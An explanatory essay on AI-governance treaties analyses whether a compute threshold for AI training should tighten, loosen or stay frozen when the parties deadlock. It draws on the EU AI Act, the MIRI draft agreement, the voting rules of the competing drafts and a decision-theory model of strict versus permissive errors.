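# Whether a deadlocked AI compute threshold should drift tighter or looser

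## How a compute threshold drifts when treaty parties cannot agree

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Several laws and many proposals for an international AI treaty impose duties or a ban on any training run above a set amount of compute, called the compute threshold. The threshold goes out of date because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations and because the largest training runs keep growing. Governments that sign such a treaty will have to revise the threshold, and at some point they may fail to agree on a new one. The treaty's default then determines whether the limit tightens, loosens or stays where it is.

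10^25 is a 1 followed by 25 zeros, and 10^26 is ten times as much. A compute threshold counts total operations rather than operations per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) compares this total to the distance a car has travelled. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) estimates that one NVIDIA A100, a chip common in AI data centres a few years ago, performs about 1.9 x 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, a 10^25 FLOP run would take a single chip about a thousand years, so developers use thousands of chips at once. Heim and Koessler put the chip rental for such a run at roughly $7 million, assuming an optimistic price and excluding staff and failed experiments. The research institute Epoch AI lists Grok 4, at about 5 x 10^26 FLOP, as the largest run it knows of.

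### Why laws count operations

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report on models above 10^26 FLOP, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

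Heim and Koessler set out the case for the measure when both numbers were new. More compute goes with lower loss, the average error in a model's predictions, a pattern researchers describe in scaling laws. Lower loss tends to go with better performance on real tasks. More capable models can do more damage if someone misuses them or if they pursue aims nobody intended, and more people will rely on them. A developer can also estimate the compute before training starts, and a cloud provider can confirm it without seeing the model's design. With a given training method, a developer cannot use less compute without getting a weaker model. Since compute costs money, a high threshold spares universities and small firms.

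Treaty parties also have to check on their rivals. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons why compute suits that purpose. Large training runs need buildings full of chips that draw a lot of power, governments can deny others access to advanced chips, and inspectors can count operations. Few alternatives suit it as well. In aviation, engineers can estimate risk from long accident records, but *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) points out that advanced AI has no such record. The paper accepts compute as a "pragmatic, albeit indirect, proxy".

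Compute predicts danger only loosely, though. Capabilities sometimes jump while loss falls smoothly. Specialised biology models may be hazardous with a small fraction of the compute that a general-purpose model takes. Harm also depends on who wants to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself. Developers can also improve a model cheaply after the main training run, and Pistillo and colleagues estimate that the gain is equivalent to 5 to 30 times more training compute. The computer scientist Sara Hooker concluded in 2024 that the link between compute and risk was too unstable to build policy on. Heim and Koessler accepted that compute is a very crude proxy but still thought it useful as an initial filter. Under their proposal, regulators would look at models that cross the threshold, then use tests of each model to decide what its developer must do.

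Later assessments still support using compute as a filter, but with less confidence. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, rated compute the best proxy available before a model's release. It also found that compute's correlation with capability had weakened, partly because newer models gain much of their ability from extra computation while answering a question. It advised regulators to use a threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models rather than track a fixed level of capability. The recommended counting rule also changed. In 2024 Heim and Koessler favoured counting only the main training run, since later fine-tuning usually added about 1 per cent. The 2025 study, which Heim also co-wrote, recommended counting by default all computation that directly contributes to adjusting the model's parameters,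 the numbers set during training.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and urged lawmakers to plan for changing the metric as well as the threshold's value. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes training thresholds as a useful pre-screen that reveals little about what happens once a model is in use. A treaty that bans training above a threshold relies more on compute than either publication does, because no test of the finished model follows.

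### What a deadlock leaves in force

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock, quoted by Pistillo and colleagues, predict that a rule based on a compute threshold will become "both overinclusive and underinclusive soon after being implemented". Domestic law deals with this by letting officials change the threshold. The American order told the Secretary of Commerce to update it regularly, and the EU's AI Act lets the Commission amend it but gives no formula for doing so.

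A treaty has no such official unless the parties create one, but drafters can put the number in an annex. Amending a treaty's main text usually requires governments to ratify the change at home, which can take years, whereas an annex can have a simpler procedure, such as a vote at a regular meeting. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, reports that the proposals' authors expect periodic revision. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, for instance, would have the parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold.

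Such a meeting can end with no decision. A deadlock is the failure of the parties to reach whatever agreement the treaty requires for changing the threshold, be it consensus or a large majority. Four defaults are possible:

- **A frozen number.** The old threshold stays in force until the parties agree on another. This is also the usual result if the drafters write nothing about deadlock.
- **A scheduled fall.** The threshold drops by a set factor at set times, for example to a third of its value each year, unless the parties decide otherwise.
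- **A scheduled rise.** The threshold grows by a set factor, or follows some outside quantity. Heim and Koessler mention tying it to the largest training run to date, or setting it at a tenth of that run.
- **A lapse.** The limit expires on a fixed date unless the parties renew it.

Letting the threshold lapse has the same effect as raising it without limit in one step. A threshold that keeps falling eventually bans almost all training runs. If it started at 10^25 FLOP and fell to a third of its value each year, it would reach 10^22 FLOP in a little over six years. Sixteen NVIDIA H100 chips can complete a run of that size in about a week, according to the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

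A treaty could also set its threshold in "effective compute", which adjusts raw FLOP for better training methods, much as economists adjust prices for inflation. The limit could then stay at 10^25 FLOP "at 2023 efficiency" without being revised. Heim and Koessler advised regulators against using effective compute because researchers do not agree on which measure of performance to use for the adjustment. Treaty parties that already cannot agree on a threshold would have to agree on that measure.

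### Three meanings of "tighter"

A diplomat who asks for a tighter threshold may want a lower number in the annex, less permitted capability, or wider coverage. Permitted capability is how capable a model someone can train while staying under the limit, and coverage is how many training runs and developers fall under the rule. On the day the parties sign, cutting the number reduces permitted capability and widens coverage, but over time the three no longer change together.

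A compute threshold can become looser and tighter at the same time, even if the number in the treaty's annex stays fixed. Algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed to reach a given capability each year, so developers can train more capable models below the threshold. In that sense, the limit is looser. Meanwhile, companies spend more on each training run, and chips get cheaper. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, shows the computing performance that a dollar buys growing by 49 per cent a year since 2023. More runs therefore cross the threshold, and the limit is tighter in the sense that it covers more of them.

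Heim and Koessler describe a "regulatory dilemma" in which a regulator has to lower a threshold to keep it tied to one level of capability, but raise it to keep start-ups and academics from falling under the rule. They attribute both pressures to algorithmic progress, which mainly explains the first. Better methods make a 10^25 FLOP run more worth paying for, but they don't make it cheaper. Most of the growth in the number of developers above the threshold comes from cheaper chips and bigger budgets.

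A threshold that falls on schedule can still become looser in effect if algorithms improve faster than it falls. Suppose that each year the threshold halves and algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability to a third. After three years the threshold is an eighth of its original level, but it permits capabilities that would have required more than three times the original threshold at the start.

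### Three years after signing

Suppose a treaty with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP is signed when the world's largest training run is 10^26 FLOP. Suppose also that training methods become three times as efficient each year and that the largest run grows four- to fivefold a year.

After three years, efficiency has improved by 3 x 3 x 3, or 27 times. A training run just under the threshold now produces a model that would have taken 2.7 x 10^26 FLOP at signing. The best model below the threshold is therefore better than any model that existed when the parties signed, a point reached shortly after the second anniversary. To hold permitted capability constant, the parties would have to divide the threshold by 27, to about 3.7 x 10^23 FLOP.

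Over the same three years, the largest run has grown by a factor of 64 to 125, to between 6.4 x 10^27 and 1.25 x 10^28 FLOP. The parties would have to raise the threshold to between 6.4 x 10^26 and 1.25 x 10^27 FLOP to keep it at a tenth of the largest run, as it was at signing.

| Choice after three years | Threshold (FLOP) | Run at signing with the same capability (FLOP) | Largest run as a multiple of the threshold |
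|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the number frozen | 10^25 | 2.7 x 10^26 | 640 to 1,250 |
| Hold permitted capability constant | 3.7 x 10^23 | 10^25 | about 17,000 to 34,000 |
| Hold the ratio to the largest run constant | 6.4 x 10^26 to 1.25 x 10^27 | 1.7 x 10^28 to 3.4 x 10^28 | 10 |

A single threshold served both aims at signing, but the thresholds that would serve them now differ by a factor of roughly 1,700 to 3,400. The gap after *t* years is (*a* x *g*)^*t*, where *a* is the yearly efficiency gain and *g* is the yearly growth of the largest run. Here, the gap multiplies by 12 to 15 with each year of deadlock.

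The growth rate is historical and may not hold. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* gives 4.4-fold a year for notable models since 2010. Its current estimate for frontier language models since 2020 is fivefold, with a 90 per cent interval from four to six. Part of the growth came from training runs getting longer, by about 1.4 times a year, and Epoch AI expects them to reach a sensible maximum of about nine months around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, fivefold growth would slow to about 3.6-fold unless developers added chips faster, but the gap after three years would still exceed 1,200. The efficiency figure is conservative, since *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports estimates from 3 to 60 times a year.

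The arithmetic also assumes that an efficiency gain applies equally to training runs of every size, and it holds capability constant rather than danger. Heim and Koessler argue that algorithmic progress sets only an upper limit on how fast a threshold might have to fall, because society may learn to defend itself against models of a given capability. But if other conditions worsened, for example because attackers became more numerous or more skilled, the threshold would have to fall faster than that limit to keep danger constant.

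### Bans and reporting duties

The consequences of setting the threshold wrong depend on what it triggers. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) distinguish thresholds above which training is prohibited from those above which it requires a licence or monitoring. In the proposals they compare, bans start at between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP, and licensing or monitoring requirements start lower.

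A strict error is a threshold set so low that it covers training that poses little danger. If the threshold triggers monitoring, the developer loses time and money to reports and inspections, and harmless models take up regulators' attention. Much of this is reversible. The EU AI Act, for example, lets a developer argue that a model above 10^25 FLOP poses no systemic risk. If the threshold triggers a prohibition, the harmless model is never trained, and the evidence that it would have been harmless is never produced. Heim and Koessler accordingly hold that stricter requirements should have higher thresholds.

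A permissive error, a threshold so high that dangerous training escapes the rule, is also worse under a ban than under monitoring. If a monitoring threshold is too high, governments find out late about a model they might still restrain by other means. A ban is meant to stop the model from existing, so correcting the threshold after the model has been trained may do little good. Barnett points out that developers can copy a trained model like any other software, so a government could hardly prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy.

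A treaty may ban training above one compute threshold and monitor it from a lower one. If a deadlock freezes both, unmonitored runs can eventually produce models as capable as those the ban originally covered. The draft superintelligence agreement would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and monitor it from 10^22. If both numbers stayed frozen and training efficiency tripled each year, then after a little over four years a run just below the monitoring threshold would match what took 10^24 FLOP at signing. To prevent this, the draft would restrict research into better training methods, and monitoring between the two thresholds is meant to reveal any progress that happens anyway. A treaty could also set a different default for each threshold for when the parties deadlock.

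The largest run is also a poor basis for setting a ban. When every party complies, nobody trains above the prohibition threshold, so the largest lawful run is just below it. A clause that set the ban at a tenth of the largest run would then cut the limit tenfold at every update, even if its drafters did not intend this. The four- to fivefold growth in the example fits a treaty that monitors large runs but allows them. Under a ban, that growth can only describe runs outside the treaty or runs that developers would have carried out if there were no ban.

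## What treaty drafts do about deadlock

No governments have yet negotiated a treaty with a compute threshold, but researchers and campaigners have written drafts. They had to decide what happens when the parties disagree. Their choices show which risks worried them and which questions they left open, but not what the United States or China would accept or whether a clause would survive a real dispute. Most of the drafters want to restrain AI development, and none had to bargain with a government that did not want to.

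Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the most detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, in November 2025. They call their numbers guesses. They cite many older treaties, but only to show that governments have accepted similar clauses before, which does not mean the clauses would work for AI.

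### The three thresholds in the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft sets its ban at 10^24 FLOP, slightly below what developers were using for models near the state of the art in August 2025. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 x 10^24. The gap was partly a buffer against better training methods, but a small one. If efficiency triples each year, a run at the limit could match DeepSeek-V3 after twelve months, and the buffer would be gone by the end of 2026. Its authors warned that by the time a treaty took effect, models trained at the limit might be much more capable than models of that size were in 2025.

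The limit is lower, at 10^23 FLOP, for further training of models that existed before the treaty. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP each, and anyone can download some of them. A treaty cannot stop people from running downloaded copies, but it can forbid the large-scale retraining that would make them much stronger.

Under the draft, monitoring starts at 10^22 FLOP, which sixteen H100 chips could reach in about a week. Sixteen H100s is also the largest cluster that anyone may keep outside monitored facilities, and a cluster that size would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. The monitoring threshold and the cluster limit therefore depend on each other. If the parties lowered the threshold to 10^21 FLOP and left the cluster limit alone, someone with sixteen unmonitored chips could exceed the new threshold in less than a day.

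A developer who plans a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP must submit its code and data and use only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must also approve the run in writing, and either country's inspectors can refuse.

### What happens when the council disagrees

An Executive Council, whose only initial members are the United States and China, controls the thresholds. Article III requires the council to decide by consensus. If it cannot, "the proposed changes are not adopted," so a deadlock leaves the thresholds unchanged.

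A technical body proposes changes to the thresholds, and it can test models trained in the monitored range to see whether the thresholds still make sense. The draft is unclear about whether the council must approve an ordinary change or only refrain from vetoing it, but either way one member's objection is enough to stop it.

The head of the technical body, the Director-General, can also change a threshold immediately if "inaction poses a security risk". The change lasts thirty days and then needs the council's approval. Suppose the technical body tests a model trained with 5 x 10^23 FLOP and finds it dangerous. The Director-General lowers the ban threshold from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP the same day, but one of the two governments on the council objects. The threshold returns to 10^24 on day 31 without the objecting government having to cast a veto, because the cut lapses unless both governments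 approve it.

The draft neither allows nor forbids the Director-General to issue the same order again. A single member probably could not dismiss a Director-General who did so, since a recall is a council decision and would also need consensus. But the term is four years, and if the council could not then agree on a successor, nobody could use the emergency power.

The lapse matters less than it seems for large runs, because the government that wanted the lower limit can still refuse each declared run above 10^22 FLOP. Either superpower can thus effectively extend the ban to the monitored range, for its own runs as well as its rival's. Either can also veto additions to the list of approved methods, so during a deadlock developers could not lawfully use new methods in monitored runs. With both the compute limit and the list frozen, permitted capability in that range would stay roughly constant,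 provided that inspectors can recognise an unlisted method.

Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval, and the list does not apply to them. If better methods made such runs dangerous, the parties would have to lower the monitoring threshold and the cluster limit, and a single veto would block both changes. A deadlock under this draft is therefore strict for monitored runs and permissive for smaller ones.

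A government that thinks the threshold is too high has cruder options. Article I forbids developing superintelligence "by any means", so a developer below the threshold could still be in violation, but the council would have to agree that it was. A party can also withdraw on twelve months' notice. It must then surrender or disable its large chip clusters, and it remains exposed to sabotage or military strikes if others have credible evidence that it is building superintelligence. On those terms, few governments could break a deadlock by threatening to leave.

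The authors defend consensus as protection against short-term pressure to relax the thresholds. Consensus also guards against the opposite danger they mention, that "overzealous actors" might impose restrictions with little benefit. It would be neutral between the two if training methods did not change, but as they improve, a fixed threshold becomes looser without a vote, while lowering it still requires both governments to agree. The draft schedules a review conference every three years, though the authors concede that the interval may have to be shorter.

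### Why the draft also bans research

The draft treaty's main answer to this problem is to stop training methods from improving. Article VIII restricts research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts research on better AI chips and on ways to spread a training run across unmonitored sites. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, stays legal.

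To keep up with methods that become three times as efficient each year, the parties would have to cut the permitted unmonitored cluster to a third of its size each year, so a limit of sixteen chips would fall to one in about two and a half years. Eventually, inspectors would have to monitor consumer computers. The authors doubt this is possible and think it would be wrong even if it were. They would rather stop methods from improving than keep lowering the limit.

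Sudden advances worry them more. The transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for the same performance by a factor of about 7.2, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. Steady progress would give the parties plenty of warning that the limit was failing, but a sudden advance of that size might give them very little. AI methods outside deep learning, the current approach based on large neural networks, might need so little computation that a compute threshold would not cover them.

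The research ban does not have to work perfectly to be useful. If methods become three times as efficient each year, they become a hundred times as efficient in a little over four years. If the ban reduced the yearly gain to 1.5-fold, the same improvement would take about eleven years, and at 1.2-fold it would take about twenty-five. How far a real ban would slow progress is unknown, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave that question to future work.

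There is some reason to think governments could enforce a research ban. The MIRI draft estimates that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, with perhaps a few hundred critical to the most advanced work, so officials could interview many of them and place auditors in risky organisations. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and a few researchers with ordinary hardware might develop a new approach unnoticed. Barnett, who also co-wrote the MIRI draft, adds that rules for human researchers will achieve far less once AI systems can automate the research. He still thinks governments would probably need some research limits to restrain AI progress for more than a few months.

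A deadlock would also weaken the research ban, because changes to the boundary between permitted and prohibited research go through Article III, just like changes to the thresholds. If somebody found a method outside the existing definitions, the Director-General could restrict it for thirty days, after which a single member could let the restriction lapse.

### The same thresholds with majority voting

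*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is another version of the draft. It has the same three thresholds, but its council has fifteen members, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected ones. If they cannot reach consensus on a change within 24 hours, a majority of those present and voting decides.

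If all fifteen members vote, eight could keep an emergency cut in force past its thirtieth day, and neither Washington nor Beijing could block it alone. Eight members could also raise the threshold. The threshold still stays the same when a proposal fails to win a majority, but deadlock is much less likely.

The two versions also differ on what happens when inspectors don't respond. *If Anyone Builds It* lets a developer start a monitored run if the treaty's agency has not responded after thirty days, although the agency can extend its review as often as it likes. In the two-member version, a run cannot start until both countries' inspectors have signed. An overworked or divided inspectorate would therefore delay runs only in the two-member version.

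According to the two-member proposal, powerful states will join a treaty only if the terms suit their security and economic interests, and under majority voting, a state that others can outvote on such matters may well stay out. Another argument for the proposal is that a small council can respond faster. Majority voting would let the treaty change its threshold even when members disagree, but the two countries that matter most might not join. They might sign a two-member treaty, but either could then block any change to the threshold.

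### How far apart the proposed numbers are

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four deal mainly with verification and set no compute threshold. The other four are the MIRI draft, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre.

| Proposal | Training banned above (FLOP) | Licence or monitoring above (FLOP) | Licence or monitoring for clusters faster than (FLOP per second) |
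|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 10^24; 10^23 for further training of older models | 10^22 | 16 H100 chips, about 1.6 x 10^16 |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 10^25 | not set | not set |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^17 |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^18 |

The bans differ by a factor of a thousand, which is a little over six years of progress at a threefold yearly gain. When signed, a ban at 10^27 FLOP would stop only runs bigger than any known today, because that threshold is about twice the largest run Epoch AI knows of. The MIRI ban would immediately forbid developers from repeating dozens of runs they have already carried out.

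Earlier proposals were just as scattered. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Robert Trager and colleagues suggested regulating models above 10^24 FLOP. Tolga Bilge would let only a joint international laboratory train models above 10^23, and nobody above 2.5 x 10^25. In 2023, Miotti and Akash Wasil wanted regulation to begin at 10^21 and a single international institution to do all training above 10^24. Miotti's later proposal in *A Narrow Path* sets its ban a thousand times higher than 10^24. The designs differ, so the comparison is rough, but better algorithms alone would have been a reason to lower the threshold. If researchers with similar aims disagree this much, governments with opposed interests may well disagree about any revision.

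### Which way the drafters expect the number to move

Those who want a ban generally expect the compute threshold to fall. In their 2023 treaty text, Miotti and Wasil recognise that dangerous systems will take less computation over time. But the text sets no voting rule for its yearly review meetings, and it leaves later adjustments to an international agency that the parties would still have to negotiate. Barnett would require governments to lower the threshold if developers become able to train catastrophically dangerous models below it. Koopmanschap and Barten also expect the threshold to fall, and warn that this will make hidden facilities harder to find.

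*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* puts more weight on speed. It proposes that an expert panel meet regularly and that regulators be able to revise the limit quickly, as the European Commission can without a vote of the full European Parliament. It also suggests that regulators run a broad set of capability tests and adjust the threshold whenever a model reaches a given score with less computation than the previous best. If a score that once took 10^25 FLOP now took 4 x 10^24, for example, the panel might cut the threshold by 60 per cent.

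The paper leaves open which tests to use and calls for a large safety margin because current tests are imprecise. A treaty would also have to settle who orders a revision. The precedents for revision that *International Agreements on AI Safety* lists are all domestic, and each relies on a single authority that can act without a rival government's consent.

The expectation that the threshold will rise comes from domestic regulation. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes 10^26 FLOP as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny, a threshold "intended to rise over time" so that it affects only a few frontier systems. He wants governments to avoid slowing low-risk training. The handful of companies that can afford the largest runs can also afford risk assessments and tests. He cites a projection that the largest run could reach 2 x 10^29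 FLOP by 2030. A threshold that kept pace with the largest run would then be 2,000 times as high as 10^26 FLOP.

Belfield describes the rise as part of national rules, not as a treaty clause. But he also proposes an international agency to harmonise and monitor those rules, and would deny advanced chips to countries without a certified system, so a habit of raising national thresholds could spread to international practice. His argument assumes that the most capable models will keep needing enormous amounts of computation. He accepts that major algorithmic improvements or advances in distributed training would make his proposals much less compelling. The same developments lead Barnett to want a lower threshold.

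Much of the disagreement about direction comes from different views of what the threshold is for. Belfield wants it to follow the frontier because he uses it to choose which models regulators examine. Barnett uses it to prevent dangerous models from existing, so he wants it to follow falling costs. *International Agreements on AI Safety* recommends a treaty that combines elements of both. A training run above the treaty's threshold would trigger audits, and a network of national AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

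### No automatic schedule in either direction

None of the three full treaty texts (the two MIRI versions and Miotti and Wasil's) changes the threshold automatically. They contain no scheduled increase, scheduled decrease or expiry date, so the threshold stays where it is unless somebody decides to change it.

The drafts use automatic rules elsewhere but attach none to the threshold itself. In the two-member version, emergency changes lapse after thirty days. If Anyone Builds It says that silence can count as approval of a training run, and that an amendment the council recommends takes effect if no party rejects it within ninety days.

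The MIRI draft does not explain the omission, but its research ban suggests a reason. If the ban worked perfectly and the threshold still fell to a third of its value each year, the limit would drop from 10^24 to about 1.2 x 10^22 FLOP after four years, close to the monitoring threshold. Developers would lose access to models that were no more dangerous than at signing. If the ban failed completely and methods kept improving threefold a year, the same schedule would only hold permitted capability constant, while a frozen limit would, after four years, allow models that would have taken 8.1 x 10^25 FLOP to train at signing.

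## Decision theory on the two kinds of error

Treaty drafters have to choose a default before anyone knows how much compute a dangerous model will take. Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, can show how the best threshold depends on the harm from each kind of error and how that threshold moves during a deadlock, though it can't supply the compute figure itself.

### The best threshold when one error costs more

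Let *x* be the threshold and *d* the least training compute that can produce a dangerous model with the methods available at the time. Both are exponents of ten, so *x* = 25 means 10^25 FLOP. An error is permissive if *x* is higher than *d* and strict if *x* is lower. Each power of ten between them adds a loss of *a* in a permissive error and *b* in a strict one.

Suppose the parties lower the threshold slightly. If *d* is already below *x*, they shrink a permissive error and save at the rate *a*. If *d* is above *x*, they enlarge a strict error and pay at the rate *b*. Lowering the threshold is therefore worthwhile as long as *a* times the probability that *d* is below *x* exceeds *b* times the probability that it is above. At the best threshold the two sides are equal, which gives:

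P(*d* < *x*) = *b* / (*a* + *b*)

If the two errors are equally harmful, the right-hand side is one half, and the parties should choose the median of their estimates of *d*. If a permissive error is nine times as harmful (*a* = 9*b*), the right-hand side is one tenth. The best threshold is then the 10th percentile of *d*, the number that the parties think has a one-in-ten chance of permitting dangerous training. Shopkeepers use the same rule to decide how much perishable stock to order. Gneiting (2011), in *Quantiles as optimal point forecasts*, showed that a percentile is still the best choice when losses don't rise in a straight line, as long as both errors are measured on the same stretched or compressed scale.

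Suppose the parties' beliefs about *d* follow a normal distribution with a mean of 26 and a standard deviation of 1. They think the most likely danger point is 10^26 FLOP, with about a two-thirds chance that the truth lies between 10^25 and 10^27. The 10th percentile of a normal distribution is 1.28 standard deviations below its mean, so the best *x* is about 24.7, or 5 x 10^24 FLOP, roughly a twentieth of the parties' central estimate.

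Bommasani and colleagues note that most risks vary continuously while a threshold draws a sharp line, so *d* is best read as the point where a run's expected harm begins to outweigh its benefits. A permissive error might also do the same harm whatever its size, since one dangerous model may be enough to cause a catastrophe. If every permissive error carried a fixed loss of 9*b*, the best threshold in the example would be about 24.4, slightly stricter than before.

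### Three years without agreement

Suppose the parties deadlock and training methods become three times as efficient each year. Then *d* falls by 0.48 powers of ten each year, and after three years its mean is about 24.6. If nothing else changed, the best threshold would fall by the same amount over those three years, to 23.3.

But the parties also become less certain over time, because they don't know exactly how fast methods are improving and their errors accumulate. If the variance (the square of the standard deviation) starts at 1 and grows by 0.25 a year, it reaches 1.75 after three years, a standard deviation of 1.32. The best threshold is then 24.57 - 1.28 x 1.32, or about 22.9 on the log scale, which is 7.5 x 10^22 FLOP. It has fallen by a factor of 70, whereas progress alone would have lowered it by a factor of 27. This means the best threshold drops to about a quarter of its value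 each year, rather than a third.

The extra fall depends on which error does more harm. If the two are equally harmful, the best threshold is the median, and growing uncertainty doesn't move it. If strict errors are nine times as harmful as permissive ones, the parties should start at 27.3, the 90th percentile, and growing uncertainty pushes the best threshold up. Progress outweighs that effect, so the best threshold still falls over the three years, but only about tenfold. In all these cases, the best threshold is lower after three years than at signing.

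With *a* = 9*b* and a starting threshold of 24.7, the possible defaults compare as follows.

| Default | *x* after three years | Chance that it permits dangerous training | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible revision | 22.9 | 10% | 2.3*b* |
| Falls to a third each year | 23.3 | 17% | 2.5*b* |
| Frozen | 24.7 | 55% | 5.9*b* |
| Rises fourfold each year | 26.5 | 93% | 18*b* |

A simple schedule does nearly as well as perfect revision, while the chance that a frozen threshold permits dangerous training rises from one in ten to slightly more than one in two. These results assume that progress continues. If a research ban stopped progress completely on the day of signing, and uncertainty also stopped growing, the loss would be 1.8*b* with the frozen threshold and 2.7*b* with the falling one.

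The drafters can't know whether methods will keep improving threefold a year or stop improving. Given the numbers above, the falling schedule has the lower expected loss if they think continued improvement is more than about 22 per cent likely. If the two errors were weighted equally, that threshold would be about 55 per cent. The choice of default therefore depends a good deal on how much worse one error is than the other, but also on the drafters' confidence in the research ban.

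*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogued past improvements in training methods and calculated what share of them researchers could have developed under various compute caps. It concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically, and that even doubling a cap changes little. Tight caps might slow progress more in the future, because the experiments behind new methods are getting larger.

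### Mistakes that nobody can undo

In the model so far, a permissive or strict error causes the parties a one-time loss. In practice, they can sometimes correct an error after learning more. Economists worked out how to value that possibility in the 1970s.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a wilderness that could not be restored once developed. If the owner may later learn how valuable the wilderness is, preserving it for now has extra value because it leaves both options open. Economists call this quasi-option value, and it exists even if the owner is not averse to risk. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result for a planned ring road around Paris that would cut through public forests. He showed that a planner who replaces uncertain quantities with their averages will make irreversible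 decisions too often.

Suppose that training runs of a certain size have a 90 per cent chance of being harmless. Allowing them gains 10 units if they are harmless and loses 80 if they are dangerous, for an average gain of 0.9 x 10 - 0.1 x 80 = 1 unit. A government that looked only at this average would allow them. If it instead waits a year and tests show whether the runs are dangerous, it gives up 2 of the 10 units if they are harmless but avoids the loss of 80 if they are dangerous. Waiting then has an average gain of 0.9 x 8 = 7.2 units.

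But if the government learns nothing during the year, waiting achieves nothing. The government faces the same gamble with a smaller benefit, for an expected value of 0.9 x 8 - 0.1 x 80 = -0.8, so it will keep the runs banned. Waiting also helps only if the government can lift the ban when the answer turns out to be good. In a deadlocked treaty, one party's veto may prevent that. A threshold that fell automatically but needed unanimous consent to rise could be as hard to reverse as the decision to train a model. Quasi-option value therefore supports a strict default more strongly when it comes with an easier procedure for relaxing it.

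Strict policies can also have irreversible costs. The OECD gives the example of money sunk into fishing boats, which the industry can't readily put to other uses. Data centres built for large training runs might be similar, although their owners could use many of the chips to run existing models. The theory is also less clear-cut for thresholds than for wildernesses. Arrow, Fisher and Henry dealt with all-or-nothing choices or linear benefits, and later economists found cases with continuous choices, such as how much pollution to allow, in which the prospect of learning did not favour restraint. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* replies that the effect holds more widely than most people had recognised. One exception is when people strongly resist shifting consumption from one period to another.

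MIRI defends the low thresholds in its draft treaty with a simpler analogy of driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* says the right response is to "slam on the brakes". The danger point is uncertain partly because it is hard to predict dangerous abilities from scaling laws, which also assume that methods and data stay the same. MIRI also thinks current models may already be close to some of the abilities it fears, such as doing AI research without human help.

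The comparison supports starting with a low threshold. It gives less support to freezing one, because as training methods improve, the same amount of compute can train more capable models, which moves the cliff edge towards the parked car. MIRI's research ban is meant to prevent this. The comparison also leaves out what the driver gives up by stopping, though MIRI concedes that too low a threshold "would leave a huge amount of value on the table".

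In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a firm and a regulator who learn about a technology both by expanding it and by letting time pass. Expansion is irreversible, and waiting delays the benefits. They prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case result from a cap on how far the technology can advance in each period, adjusted as new information arrives. Among the policies that achieve this result in their model, it is the only one the regulator will still want to follow later.

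The result counts against both a frozen number and a rigid schedule, because neither responds to evidence. But it assumes a single regulator who can move the cap, and in a deadlock no one can. The nearest substitute would be a clause that made the test-based revisions in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* automatic, using tests the parties had chosen in advance.

### Precaution has costs too

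People who favour a tighter default often appeal to the precautionary principle, the idea that regulators should restrict a risky activity before science has proved it harmful. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objected that the strong form of this principle "leads in no direction at all". Regulating and not regulating both create risks, so a principle that forbids every risky step forbids both. He thinks the principle seems to offer guidance only because people overlook some of the risks, for instance because they feel losses more keenly than gains they never received.

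That bias may well affect a ban on training. A model that causes harm makes news, but nobody can point to the medicine that a banned model would have helped to discover. The formula for the best threshold includes such losses in *b*, and so avoids Sunstein's paradox, but the parties still have to estimate them.

Sunstein accepts precaution in some cases. He later proposed an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for worst cases to which nobody can assign probabilities, with the condition that governments choose the least costly methods. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that this principle justifies regulating AI without conclusive evidence of an existential threat. An article on the legal site Lawfare likewise defends "maximin", the rule of choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad.

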